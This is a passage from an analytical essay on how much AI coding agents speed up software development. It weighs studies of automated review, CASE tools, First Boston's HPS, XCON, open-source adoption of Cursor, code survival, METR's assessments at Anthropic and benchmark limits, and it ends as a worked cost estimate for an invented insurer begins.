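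Automating the reviews could save much more time. The 100-hour feature in the earlier example takes 30 hours of coding, 20 of review and 50 of other work. If coding takes half as long and review takes no human time, the feature takes 65 hours and the speed ratio is 1.54, compared with 1.43 if coding is instant and review is unchanged. If both took no time, the ratio would be 2.

The published evidence mostly concerns whether automatic review comments are useful. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines. Its users resolved about 40% of its comments. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that human reviewers had made on the same changes. It also raised many points the reviewers had not, about 40% of which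 were meaningful. On that evidence, it would have been useful alongside a human reviewer but a bad replacement for one. Newer models may well do better.

Useful comments don't necessarily save time. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which AI reviewers could reduce manual effort but could also add comments without making reviews quicker. If a person still has to read every line and the machine's comments as well, the bottleneck gets worse. The large saving comes only when a team lets software approve some changes on its own.

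That is reasonable for a change that is easy to test and undo, such as a new colour for a button. It is much riskier when the request could be misunderstood. If an agent wrongly applies a discount before tax, and a reviewing agent built on the same model makes the same mistake, the second check adds little. A colleague who knows the customer might notice the error at once.

This limit seems to hold even at Anthropic, probably the company most likely to have got past it. Its engineers were merging over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Since nobody can carefully read 45 times as much code, much of the checking must have become automatic or lighter. Yet O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reported that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, and that verification,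 code review and security had become the bottlenecks. Review capacity can evidently grow a great deal and still hold a team back if the supply of code grows faster.

None of these studies of automated review measured whether more software reached users. A company could find out by letting an agent approve low-risk changes for a random half of its teams, then comparing their releases, serious faults and hours of human review with those of the other half.

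## Following the tool past its first year

Most of the measurements so far cover hours, weeks or a few months of use, and a tool's effect can change a great deal after that. The gain grows as people get better at using the tool and build up code they can reuse. But they also have to maintain what it produced, and many stop using it.

### CASE tools and the learning curve

Many companies that bought CASE tools in the late 1980s hardly used them, and critics called such software "shelfware". *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study which found that, a year after the tools arrived, 70% of the tools and techniques were unused, 25% were used by only one group, and 5% were widely used, but not to full capacity. A later survey of computing departments across the United States found that those with CASE used it for about 60% of development tasks, but typically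 in only a few projects.

Where people did use the tools, the studies in Glass's survey mostly found modest gains. Lauber and Lempp reported higher costs for requirements and design, lower costs for coding and checking, and a net saving of 9%. When Myers asked users and their managers for their opinions, the average gain they reported was about 10% and the largest was 25%. But another study found gains of 40% on one project and 128% on a second.

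Timing may explain some of this spread. Kemerer described an S-shaped curve in which performance falls below its old level when a team adopts a tool, then recovers and eventually levels off above it. Estimates of how long the dip lasted varied. One consulting firm's model predicted a return to the old productivity in about six months, while another's predicted more than a year, or more than two years for a mixture of products from different vendors. Yet in a survey of people who used CASE for coding and testing, more than a third claimed to be fully proficient within two months. Even if they were, being proficient with a tool doesn't guarantee that it speeds up a project.

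The trade publication CASE Outlook told managers to plan for half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that. On those assumptions, a team does nine months' worth of work in its first year, a 25% loss. It makes up the lost work 18 to 22 months after the start, and over three years it comes out 12% to 25% ahead. CASE Outlook admitted that it had no quantitative studies, so these figures are a guess. But if they are roughly right, a manager who cancels the tool after a year loses three months' work and gets none of the later gain.

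Manufacturers have long used a formula for this kind of learning. On the traditional "80% curve", each doubling of the number of units produced cuts the average cost by 20%:

average cost = cost of the first unit × n^(−0.322)

Suppose a project costs 100 by the old method and the first one with CASE costs 120, but the average cost with CASE falls to 96 after two projects and 77 after four. A company that stops after one project will conclude that CASE raises costs by a fifth.

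Kemerer doubted that the formula would fit software without changes, because it came from factories that made the same thing repeatedly. Software projects differ in size and kind, and the team may change from one to the next. He suggested a model that also allowed for forgetting. A company that uses its tool on one large project every three years may never get much better at using it, because the people who learned the most will have left.

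He also warned that pilot projects can be unrepresentative. Volunteers for a pilot tend to adopt new technology quickly, and people often work harder when somebody is measuring them. Pilots can therefore overstate a tool's benefit, but they can also understate it because everyone is still learning. Without later projects to compare, nobody can tell which error is larger.

*The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997) reports a four-year study of more than 100 projects at 15 large companies, in which 57 of the projects were completed. Projects that relied more on CASE tools for coding and testing were more likely to finish late. CASE use had no direct effect on user satisfaction or on labour cost per unit of software. Among teams that made heavy use of both CASE and structured methods, which are formal procedures for analysis and design,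 more tool use was associated with better ratings from the managers who had commissioned the systems, but also with longer delays.

Guinan and colleagues compared each project with its own planned schedule, so a project could count as late even if CASE had sped it up. If a manager expects CASE to cut a 15-month job to 9 months and it takes 12, the project is three months late but still three months faster than before. The researchers suspected that developers had expected too much of the tools.

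They also reported a "50 percent performance improvement" for teams that combined CASE with structured methods, but their detailed results don't support that phrase. In this group, the use of tools and methods accounted for 51% of the variation in managers' ratings. That figure measures how well usage predicts the ratings, and it could be just as high if the best and worst projects differed by only a few percent. The analysis also had eight possible predictors and used only some of the 57 projects, so part of the 51% is probably due to chance.

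Their findings on training are more useful to a manager. The average team got less than two days of instruction in its tools, often months before using them. Teams with more tool training had happier users but longer project delays. Among teams that also had general training in software development, those that used the tools more had happier users and shorter delays.

### First Boston's pilots and its real projects

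The investment bank First Boston is one of the few companies where pilot projects can be compared with ordinary work. In 1986 it committed $65 million, later increased to as much as $100 million, to building its own CASE tool and a new set of trading applications. The tool, High Productivity Systems (HPS), let developers write in one simple language and translated their code into Cobol, C and other languages for the bank's various computers. It also stored finished screens, rules and reports in a central library for other developers to reuse.

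In *Measuring the Development Performance of Integrated Computer Aided Software Engineering (I-CASE)*, Banker and Kauffman (1992) compared three pilots with 20 real projects. They measured each program's size in function points, so extra code alone didn't make a program count as larger. Function points count what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces, with an adjustment for complexity.

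| Work done with HPS | Function points delivered | Function points per person-month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: retail sales tracker, one developer | 373 | 149 |
| Pilot: information system for executives, seven developers | 1,509 | 175 |
| Pilot: trader's workstation | 1,389 | 272 |
| First year: 13 real projects | 7,704 | 15.6 |
| Second year: 7 real projects | 19,671 | 121.6 |

Consultants had estimated that large financial institutions without HPS usually produced 8 to 10 function points per person-month. First Boston's managers thought this rate applied to the bank too, but nobody there had measured it. Against a baseline of 8, the pilots were 19 to 34 times as fast as the old methods, while the first year's real projects were only about twice as fast.

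The pilots had several advantages. They began after somebody had decided what to build, though Banker and Kauffman had already cut the measured rates by about 40% to allow for this. The executives' system deliberately used many features that HPS was thought to support well. The team that built the trader's workstation had already built a version of it at another institution. On the last task of the sales tracker, the developer, who was about to go on holiday, worked at three times her average rate.

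*Reuse and Productivity in Integrated Computer-Aided Software Engineering* (Banker and Kauffman, 1991) lists results for each of the 20 real projects. The median was about 20 function points per person-month, and only two projects beat the slowest pilot. The later paper wrongly states that no real project reached 200, when the 1991 paper lists one at 287. Even so, the pilots were a very poor guide to a typical project's productivity.

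Part of the nearly eightfold rise in productivity, from 15.6 to 121.6 in a year, came from a change in the kind of work. HPS was much better at online applications, in which users get an immediate response, than at batch programs, which process records in bulk. Batch programs made up eight of the 13 projects in the first year but only one of the seven in the second. Productivity rose from 32.1 to 135.4 on online work and from 9.4 to 38.4 on batch work, about fourfold in each case. The shift towards online work accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.9. The batch figure for the second year comes from a single project.

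Banker and Kauffman attributed much of the fourfold improvement in a year to reuse. In the first year, developers built about 55% of the parts in their applications from scratch. By the second year, the share had fallen to 25%, as the library had more parts to reuse and developers had learned how to search it. The least productive of the 20 projects reused nothing, while the most productive built only 16% of its parts from scratch. In their statistical model, halving the share of new parts was associated with about 3.8 times as much output from the same labour.

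Reuse may not have caused the whole difference. A project that resembles earlier ones can reuse more of their parts, but it would also have been easier to write by hand, because the developers already understood the problem. The sample may also overstate productivity with HPS, because Banker and Kauffman left out one project with very low productivity, which had suffered from changing requirements and interruptions. They also left out several projects that lacked adequate records, as badly run projects often do.

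Reuse also depended on how the bank organised its staff, so a buyer could not have predicted it from the features of HPS alone. The developer who wrote a part was responsible for making it work in every application that used it. To avoid this, developers encouraged colleagues to copy a part, change it slightly and rename it, which made the colleague responsible for the copy. Banker and Kauffman suggested appointing an administrator to take over finished parts.

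Some of the labour in the first year went into building parts that later projects used, so it makes sense to pool the two years. Together, the 20 projects delivered about 42 function points per person-month, four to five times the estimated old rate. Seven project managers had guessed that conventional development would take 115% longer, or 2.15 times as long, so on this evidence they underestimated the tool.

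But HPS itself was expensive. At an illustrative $10,000 per person-month, producing the same function points at the old rate would have cost about $34 million, roughly half of what the bank initially committed to the tool and the applications. To recover its money, First Boston needed more years of use or outside customers. It sold the trading applications to its competitor Kidder Peabody in 1988, and the retailer Carter Hawley Hale bought HPS.

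### XCON and the first commercial expert systems

XCON, the most famous expert system of the 1980s, configured computers rather than writing programs. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX machines as collections of processors, disks, cabinets and cables, and XCON checked that each order was complete and worked out how the parts should fit together. It became the showpiece for expert systems, including those that were supposed to automate programming.

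John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed the system under the name R1. In a test in late 1979, it configured 50 orders, and experts who examined the results found 12 errors in its knowledge. After the developers corrected the rules, R1 configured all 50 correctly, but these were the same orders they had used to repair the system.

Digital began using the system in 1980. In 1984 Judith Bachant and McDermott reported that it had grown from fewer than 800 rules to more than 3,000 in four years of use. Some of the growth came from correcting mistakes, and some from new products and tasks that Digital added. By 1987 the system had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. Each change could affect how other rules behaved. The system became so hard to modify that Digital's engineers had to develop a new way of organising the rules.

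The upkeep was apparently worth it for Digital. Digital's own staff estimated in 1989 that XCON and related systems brought a net return of more than $40 million a year. The company also kept paying for the maintenance for years, which is better evidence of value than a demonstration. Few other companies had enough complicated orders to justify a permanent team of rule writers.

T. Grandon Gill traced the rest of the first wave of commercial expert systems in a telephone survey in late 1992, published in 1995. Only about a third were still in active use and under maintenance. Some systems were lost because users had not accepted them, and others because the developers left, nobody took over the maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Technical or economic failure did not explain most of the losses.

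Gill's result makes XCON a poor guide to the fate of a typical expert system. It also shows why a successful pilot is not enough. A system can give correct answers and save money in its first year, then become useless because the only person who understands its rules takes another job. However, a system that paid for itself in two years and was then abandoned along with the product it supported was still worth building.

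### Open-source projects after adopting Cursor

Coding agents are much easier to start using than CASE tools, and their early results can look like the reverse of Kemerer's dip. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used difference-in-differences to compare 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, and developers added three to five times as many lines in the first month. After two months, neither measure showed a significant gain.

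Other changes lasted. Over the period after adoption, warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and complexity, a score for how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow, rose by 42%. Most of both increases seems to come from the projects having more code. After adjusting for the size of the code, He and colleagues found that Cursor added about 9% to complexity and had no significant effect on warnings. More code is fine if people need what it does, but somebody has to maintain it.

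One possible reason the speed faded is that complicated code is slower to change. He and colleagues found evidence for this, but they estimate that complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers also became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Speed did remain higher in months when somebody edited the project's Cursor settings. This is only weak support for the idea that developers stopped using it, because people edit settings when they are already working on a project, and those months would probably have produced more code anyway.

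If abandonment is the main cause, the average is a poor guide to how the tool affected people who kept using it. A manager who expects half the staff to give up should count that loss, but an individual who likes Cursor doesn't have to assume that its benefit will vanish after two months. The study followed projects for only about six months after adoption and covered models from 2024 and early 2025, so it can't show what happens in a second year or with current agents.

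Later studies suggest that a tool's effect depends a good deal on the project's history and habits. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that agents raised commits by 36% and lines added by 77% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools. In projects that already used an AI code editor, neither measure changed significantly. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

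*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that projects that gave their agents structured written instructions had smaller increases in complexity and warnings than other projects, but similar changes in speed. Guinan and colleagues found something similar about structured methods and CASE. The instructions may explain part of the difference, but teams that write them are probably more careful in other ways too. The result for warnings is less certain than the result for complexity, because the projects without such instructions already showed signs of trouble with warnings before they began using agents.

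Studies without a comparison group can show large rises or falls in activity that the tool may not have caused. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted 270 commits before and 1,841 after a small set of projects adopted the agent OpenHands, a ratio of 6.8. Several of these projects had barely started when they adopted it, so their activity was bound to rise, and the study cautions against treating the ratio as the agent's effect. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that average commits per project fell from 19.2 a month before AI adoption to 7.7 afterwards. Open-source projects often slow down as they age or their owners lose interest, so this drop doesn't show that AI made anyone slower. The same study found no broad decline in quality, but projects took longer to resolve issues.

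### How long agent-written code lasts

If agents write poor code, people should soon have to replace it. Researchers have therefore begun to measure how long a line survives before somebody changes or deletes it. Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasted longer than code from any of the five agents they studied, but Xia and Miller found that agent-written and human lines disappeared at similar rates.

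Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much such verdicts depend on the method. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects and analysed them in 88 ways. The code attributed to agents came from supervised ones such as Copilot and from the autonomous agent Devin.

The choice of which files to count can greatly affect the results. Projects often contain code copied from elsewhere or generated by other software, and an update can replace all of it at once. Such files held 34% of the human lines but under 4% of the agents' lines. When Rahman and colleagues left them out, developers had changed 30% of human lines and 23% of agent lines by the end of 2025. With those files included, the human figure rose to 50% and the agent figure stayed at 23%. Including them makes human code look more than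 twice as likely to need changing as agent code, mainly because people had added more such files.

The results also depend on whether each line is treated as a separate piece of evidence. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 of Devin's lines. Counting these as 128 independent changes makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because one person made one decision. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people changed Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. They found no difference when they compared code within the same project.

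The results for supervised agents were more consistent. Half or more of the analyses found that their code lasted significantly longer than human code, and almost none found the opposite. The evidence from these projects therefore gives little support to the "disposable code" theory, which holds that projects merge agents' work quickly and soon have to replace it. However, most of the supervised code came from Copilot, so the results may not apply to other agents.

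Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people may keep changing a useful feature to extend it and leave a useless one untouched for years. Rahman and colleagues looked at why people made the changes. Simple rules based on keywords in commit messages suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code, but the rules agreed poorly with human judges. For example, they classed the restyling of the 128 lines as a bug fix because its message began with "fix". Labels from three language models agreed with the judges' labels about as well as two people's labels agreed with each other, and the models' labels showed no such difference. After correcting for the models' errors, the researchers found that about one change in four fixed a defect, whether an agent or a person had written the code.

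Even if agents' code needs no more fixing than human code, a project that merges more of it will have more to maintain. In this sample, people made 88% of the commits that changed agents' code. For Devin's code, agents (almost always Devin itself) made 30% of the follow-up pull requests within a week of merging, but only 14% of the commits that changed the code over the whole period. Many of Devin's early changes only finished the original task. A study that stopped after a week would have made Devin appear about twice as able to maintain its own code. All this code dates from before August 2025, and today's agents may do more of their own maintenance.

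## Checking whether the field studies understate the tool

Programmers can underrate a tool as badly as its makers oversell it. Many doubted FORTRAN, the language IBM released for its 704 computer in 1957, because they didn't believe a compiler could match code written by hand. They had good reason, since earlier automatic coding systems often made programs run five or ten times slower. That slowdown was hardly noticeable on older machines, where programs already spent most of their time in slow floating-point routines. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, so any wasted instructions would be obvious.

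John Backus, who led the project, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II and III* (1978) that his team also worried that customers might reject the compiler if the programs it produced ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. The team therefore put much of its effort into making those programs efficient.

IBM's published evidence for FORTRAN would not have satisfied a careful buyer. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) described a single job, chosen by the system's builders. After a one-day course, a programmer spent four hours writing 47 FORTRAN statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions. The first run gave wrong output, and the programmer found and corrected the faulty statement. He guessed that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program noticeably faster. If his guess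 was right and a day was eight hours, FORTRAN made the coding six times as fast, or twice as fast if the course is counted. The paper itself warned that one job chosen by a system's builders is seldom a good measure of its usefulness.

FORTRAN was nevertheless about as good as the example implied. According to Backus, a survey in April 1958, a year after the release, found that more than half of 26 sites with a 704 were using it for more than half of their problems. A site with doubts could time the compiler's output against hand-written code without waiting for a published study. But IBM also overpromised, predicting in 1954 that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which it did not do.

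Rejecting the FORTRAN compiler in 1957 would have been a mistake, even though there was no good evidence for it at the time. Today's buyers have much better studies, but most of them describe tools that developers have since replaced.

### How old the evidence is

| Study | Tools | Period of use | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot's autocomplete | Experiments that began between September 2022 and autumn 2023 | 2025 |
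| METR's first trial | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| He and colleagues | Cursor | Projects that adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025 | 2025 |
| METR's second experiment | Newer assistants and agents | From August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Heilman and colleagues | Copilot | February to December 2025 | 2026 |
| Chen and Stratton | Assistants and, later, agents | January 2021 to March 2026 | 2026 |
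| Demirer and colleagues | Copilot, then agents | People who adopted Copilot in 2022 or agents in 2025 | 2026 |
| Hua | Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | Mainly June and July 2026 | November 2026 |

None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which developers can use in December 2026. Even Hua, who published about five months after the suspension of Fable 5 began, wrote about a model that was by then two versions old. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, found it hard to think of tasks the model couldn't do. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Parrott and Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reported that it could run for days on coding problems that Fable 5 had failed to solve. Fable 5.2 was out by mid-November.

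The publication date can also make the evidence look newer than it is. Chen and Stratton's records run to March 2026, but their estimate for agents also averages over earlier months. Suppose agents have no effect on a firm's output for nine months, then a better model arrives and they raise it by 20% for the next three months. The average gain for the year is 5%, but a manager deciding what to do next needs to know that the current gain is 20%.

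The age of the tools also explains part of the gap between what people report about AI and what experiments measure. METR pointed out that, apart from its own trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, so the surveys mostly covered better tools. Age can't explain the whole gap, because the developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much the tools helped them on the same tasks that METR had timed.

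A field study of an old version understates the current tool only if the newer version does better on comparable work, and that needs evidence. Without it, a vendor could blame any bad result on the previous version. In New Jersey, Price Waterhouse's advisers expected new releases of Ideal to fix its problems, but thousands of drivers got their documents late.

### One task and two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) supplied some evidence of this kind at the end of November. Bravansky and Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (giving an existing model further training). They randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

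This design avoids the main problems of METR's second experiment, in which many developers refused to work without AI or held back tasks. Everyone in the pilot had an AI model, and nobody could choose the task. Bravansky and Mahamud also counted only the time when the person was working, so time when the agent ran alone did not make the agent look slow.

A 1.8-fold speedup is large for two models released only about four months apart. But it is measured against an older agent, and the pilot had no group working without AI. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 had slowed them to 0.8 of their normal speed, Fable 5 would have made them only 1.4 times as fast. The 18% time saving in METR's second experiment, a ratio of 1.22, shouldn't be multiplied by 1.8 to fill this gap, because the two numbers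 come from different kinds of work. The pilot was also a first try at the method, on one task.

The size of the gain depends on whether a study measures time or results. Suppose the script takes 100 minutes to run at first. People with Opus 4.6 get it down to 40 minutes after eight hours of work. People with Fable 5 reach 40 minutes after 4.4 hours, but by then they have made most of the easy improvements, and they finish at 35. Measured by the time needed to reach 40 minutes, people with Fable 5 are 1.8 times as fast, but their finished script takes 12.5% less time to run. Most studies of ordinary projects record what people finished and not how long it took, so they can miss a gain in time.

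### Inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to AP (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

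METR mainly measured how fast the models' scores improved. This has an advantage over counting lines of code, because the purpose of the code is to produce better models. If agents wrote millions of useless lines, the count would rise but the models would not improve any faster.

The estimate is uncertain, however. According to Lorica, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. A figure of 1.1 is consistent with almost no change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 and describes the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

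METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 0.8 of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have raised it by a factor of about 1.7.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it said much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore closer to an auditor's opinion than to an experiment that someone else could repeat. It still deserves more weight than Anthropic's surveys of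 its own staff. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) criticised one of those surveys for its small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

### What eight times as much code could mean

The most ambitious argument for a large gain starts from the volume of code. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic itself called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who was giving a personal view that some colleagues reject, asked how much of an overstatement it could be. His simplest model is:

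gain in output = (growth in code)^β

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives a gain of √8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with coding.

Kwa argues that once the growth in code is known, the estimated gain depends less than it might seem on whether the rest of the work is a bottleneck. If other work severely limits output, researchers would move their time away from coding, so code could have grown eightfold only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a great deal of time for the other work. If extra code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would produce the same eightfold growth. Across a wide range between these extremes, the estimated gain stays between about 2.7 and 2.9.

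Kwa then allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. Adjusting for wordier code lowers it further. In METR's first trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real growth is about 4.4-fold and the gain is roughly 2, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

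This is a serious argument, but it assumes that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. The study by Demirer and colleagues suggests otherwise. Developers who adopted supervised agents wrote 741% more lines, or 8.4 times as many. Kwa's simple formula would convert that to a 2.9-fold gain, yet their releases rose by only 20%. The gap is too wide to ignore, although the comparison is rough because those developers may have spent a different share of their time on coding and Anthropic counts only merged code.

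People also use AI for things they would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa mentions a colleague's tool for drawing a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. If it would have taken 20 hours by hand and took one hour with AI, the work went 20 times as fast, but the result may have been worth only two hours of work. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

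METR's assessment allows a rough check on Kwa. The pace of AI research depends on computing power as well as labour, and Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55. A 1.7-fold gain in pace would then require about 2.6 times as much effective labour, which is close to Kwa's figure of 2.5.

But by the third quarter, code per engineer had reached 45 times the 2024 average. The simple formula now gives a gain of 6.7, much more than METR's findings imply for about the same period. Some of the difference may come from delay, because research done in September improves a model that comes out months later. The main reason is probably that much of the newest code is worth less than the code people used to write by hand. An effective gain of 2 or 3 for Anthropic's researchers is believable, and well above what studies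 of ordinary companies have found.

### Why ordinary projects can look flat

A gain of that size at Anthropic is compatible with Hua's finding that merge rates in ordinary projects barely changed when Fable 5 disappeared and returned. One difference is whether progress toward the goal can be measured automatically. An agent trying to make a script run faster can time it after every attempt, so it can try hundreds of changes overnight without asking anyone which is better. Tom's Hardware reports that on an Anthropic test of this kind, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview less than a year later. Agents have no comparable measure when the task is to make an invoice "clearer" for customers.

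The users also differ. Anthropic's researchers get new models early, understand them unusually well, and have plenty of difficult work for them. In METR's survey, people who used AI more or had more experience with it reported larger gains. That may partly reflect enthusiasm, and people who gain the most also have the most reason to keep using it.

Most work may also be too easy for a better model to matter, as Hua suggested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Suppose a team has 95 one-hour tasks a month and five hard ones that take 20 hours each. If a new model halves the time for the hard tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the team's total falls from 195 hours to 145, a saving of about a quarter. The typical task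 still takes an hour, and a study that covered only the one-hour tasks would find no gain. METR's first trial, whose tasks took two hours on average, could have missed most of such a gain.

By the same arithmetic, if a team has no 20-hour tasks, or nobody thinks of giving them to the agent, the better model saves nothing and the flat result is correct for that team. Whether a study understates the tool therefore depends on the work a buyer has in mind. Hua's merge rate was also too close to its ceiling to show much of a gain.

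### Why capability is getting harder to measure

Benchmarks have a similar ceiling. If one model passes 95% of a test and its successor passes 99%, the score rises by only four points even though failures fall by four fifths. In a 2026 report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that public models were quickly getting better at AI research work and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure.

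METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long a person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Measuring a model that can work for days requires tasks that take people days, and these are expensive to add. Hiring ten people to attempt a single 40-hour task at $150 an hour, the rate METR paid in its first trial, would cost $60,000.

The human times are uncertain even for the shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, noted that METR averaged only the successful human attempts and used rough estimates for tasks that nobody had completed. Allowing for the failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ in speed, and an error as large as the typical difference between them would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported horizon of ten hours could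 then be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The rate of improvement is much more certain. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If the true horizons are 2.3 times the reported ones, a rise from five hours to ten becomes a rise from 11.5 to 23, which is still a doubling. An error that grows with difficulty would distort the trend. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its fastest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

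Models are improving fast on tasks like METR's, but the length of a model's time horizon doesn't show how much time a particular company saves. A model with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the person who has to find the failures may lose much of the time the successes saved.

### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where a test or proof can show whether the answer is right, and on open-ended tasks, where somebody has to judge. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. On this view, the modest field results are roughly what one should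 expect, and a better model will not change them by itself.

Much of the recent evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, but specifically on verifiable tasks, and thought the model unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

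The best reply is that the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks can widen while performance improves on both. If success on verifiable tasks rises from 50% to 90% and success on open-ended tasks rises from 20% to 50%, the gap grows from 30 points to 40, but the agent also becomes two and a half times as likely to succeed at open-ended work. Something like this seems to be happening in programming. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. An agent also doesn't have to meet an employee's standard to save the employee time. If it drafts in minutes what would take someone eight hours, and correcting the draft takes three hours, the speed ratio is still about 2.7.

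People can also make some open-ended work verifiable, much as Claude could check Rašić's browser against Chromium. For example, a company replacing an old payroll system can run both systems on last year's data and look for differences, though this takes effort.

The reply is weaker on organisations. Individual programmers have taken up agents about as readily as their predecessors took up FORTRAN. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. A company can buy licences in a day, but it takes longer to decide which changes can skip human review and who is responsible when one goes wrong. Chen and Stratton found that the gains from agents stalled at this point. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year,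 but Anthropic builds the models and has more reason than almost any other company to reorganise around them. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about the next few months at a typical company, but their argument gives no reason to treat an estimate made with 2025 tools as an upper limit on what a company that reorganises can gain.

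## Turning a demonstration into an estimate for one's own work

Suppose an insurer with 40 developers is deciding whether to buy a coding agent. The vendor shows that the agent resolves 80% of the issues in a benchmark and that developers using it finished a set of coding jobs in 50 minutes each instead of 100. The insurer wants to know how much more software the same staff would finish next year. The insurer and its records are invented, but the studies it consults are real.

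Each developer works about 130 hours a month and costs $100 an hour. The agent costs $260 per developer per month, or 2% of the staff cost, so it pays for itself if it saves 20 of every 1,000 hours worked.

### From the vendor's figures to hours saved

The insurer first tries the agent on 20 of its own jobs. It then works out:

hours saved = coding hours × suitable share × (acceptance rate × saving when accepted − hidden work) − extra hours elsewhere

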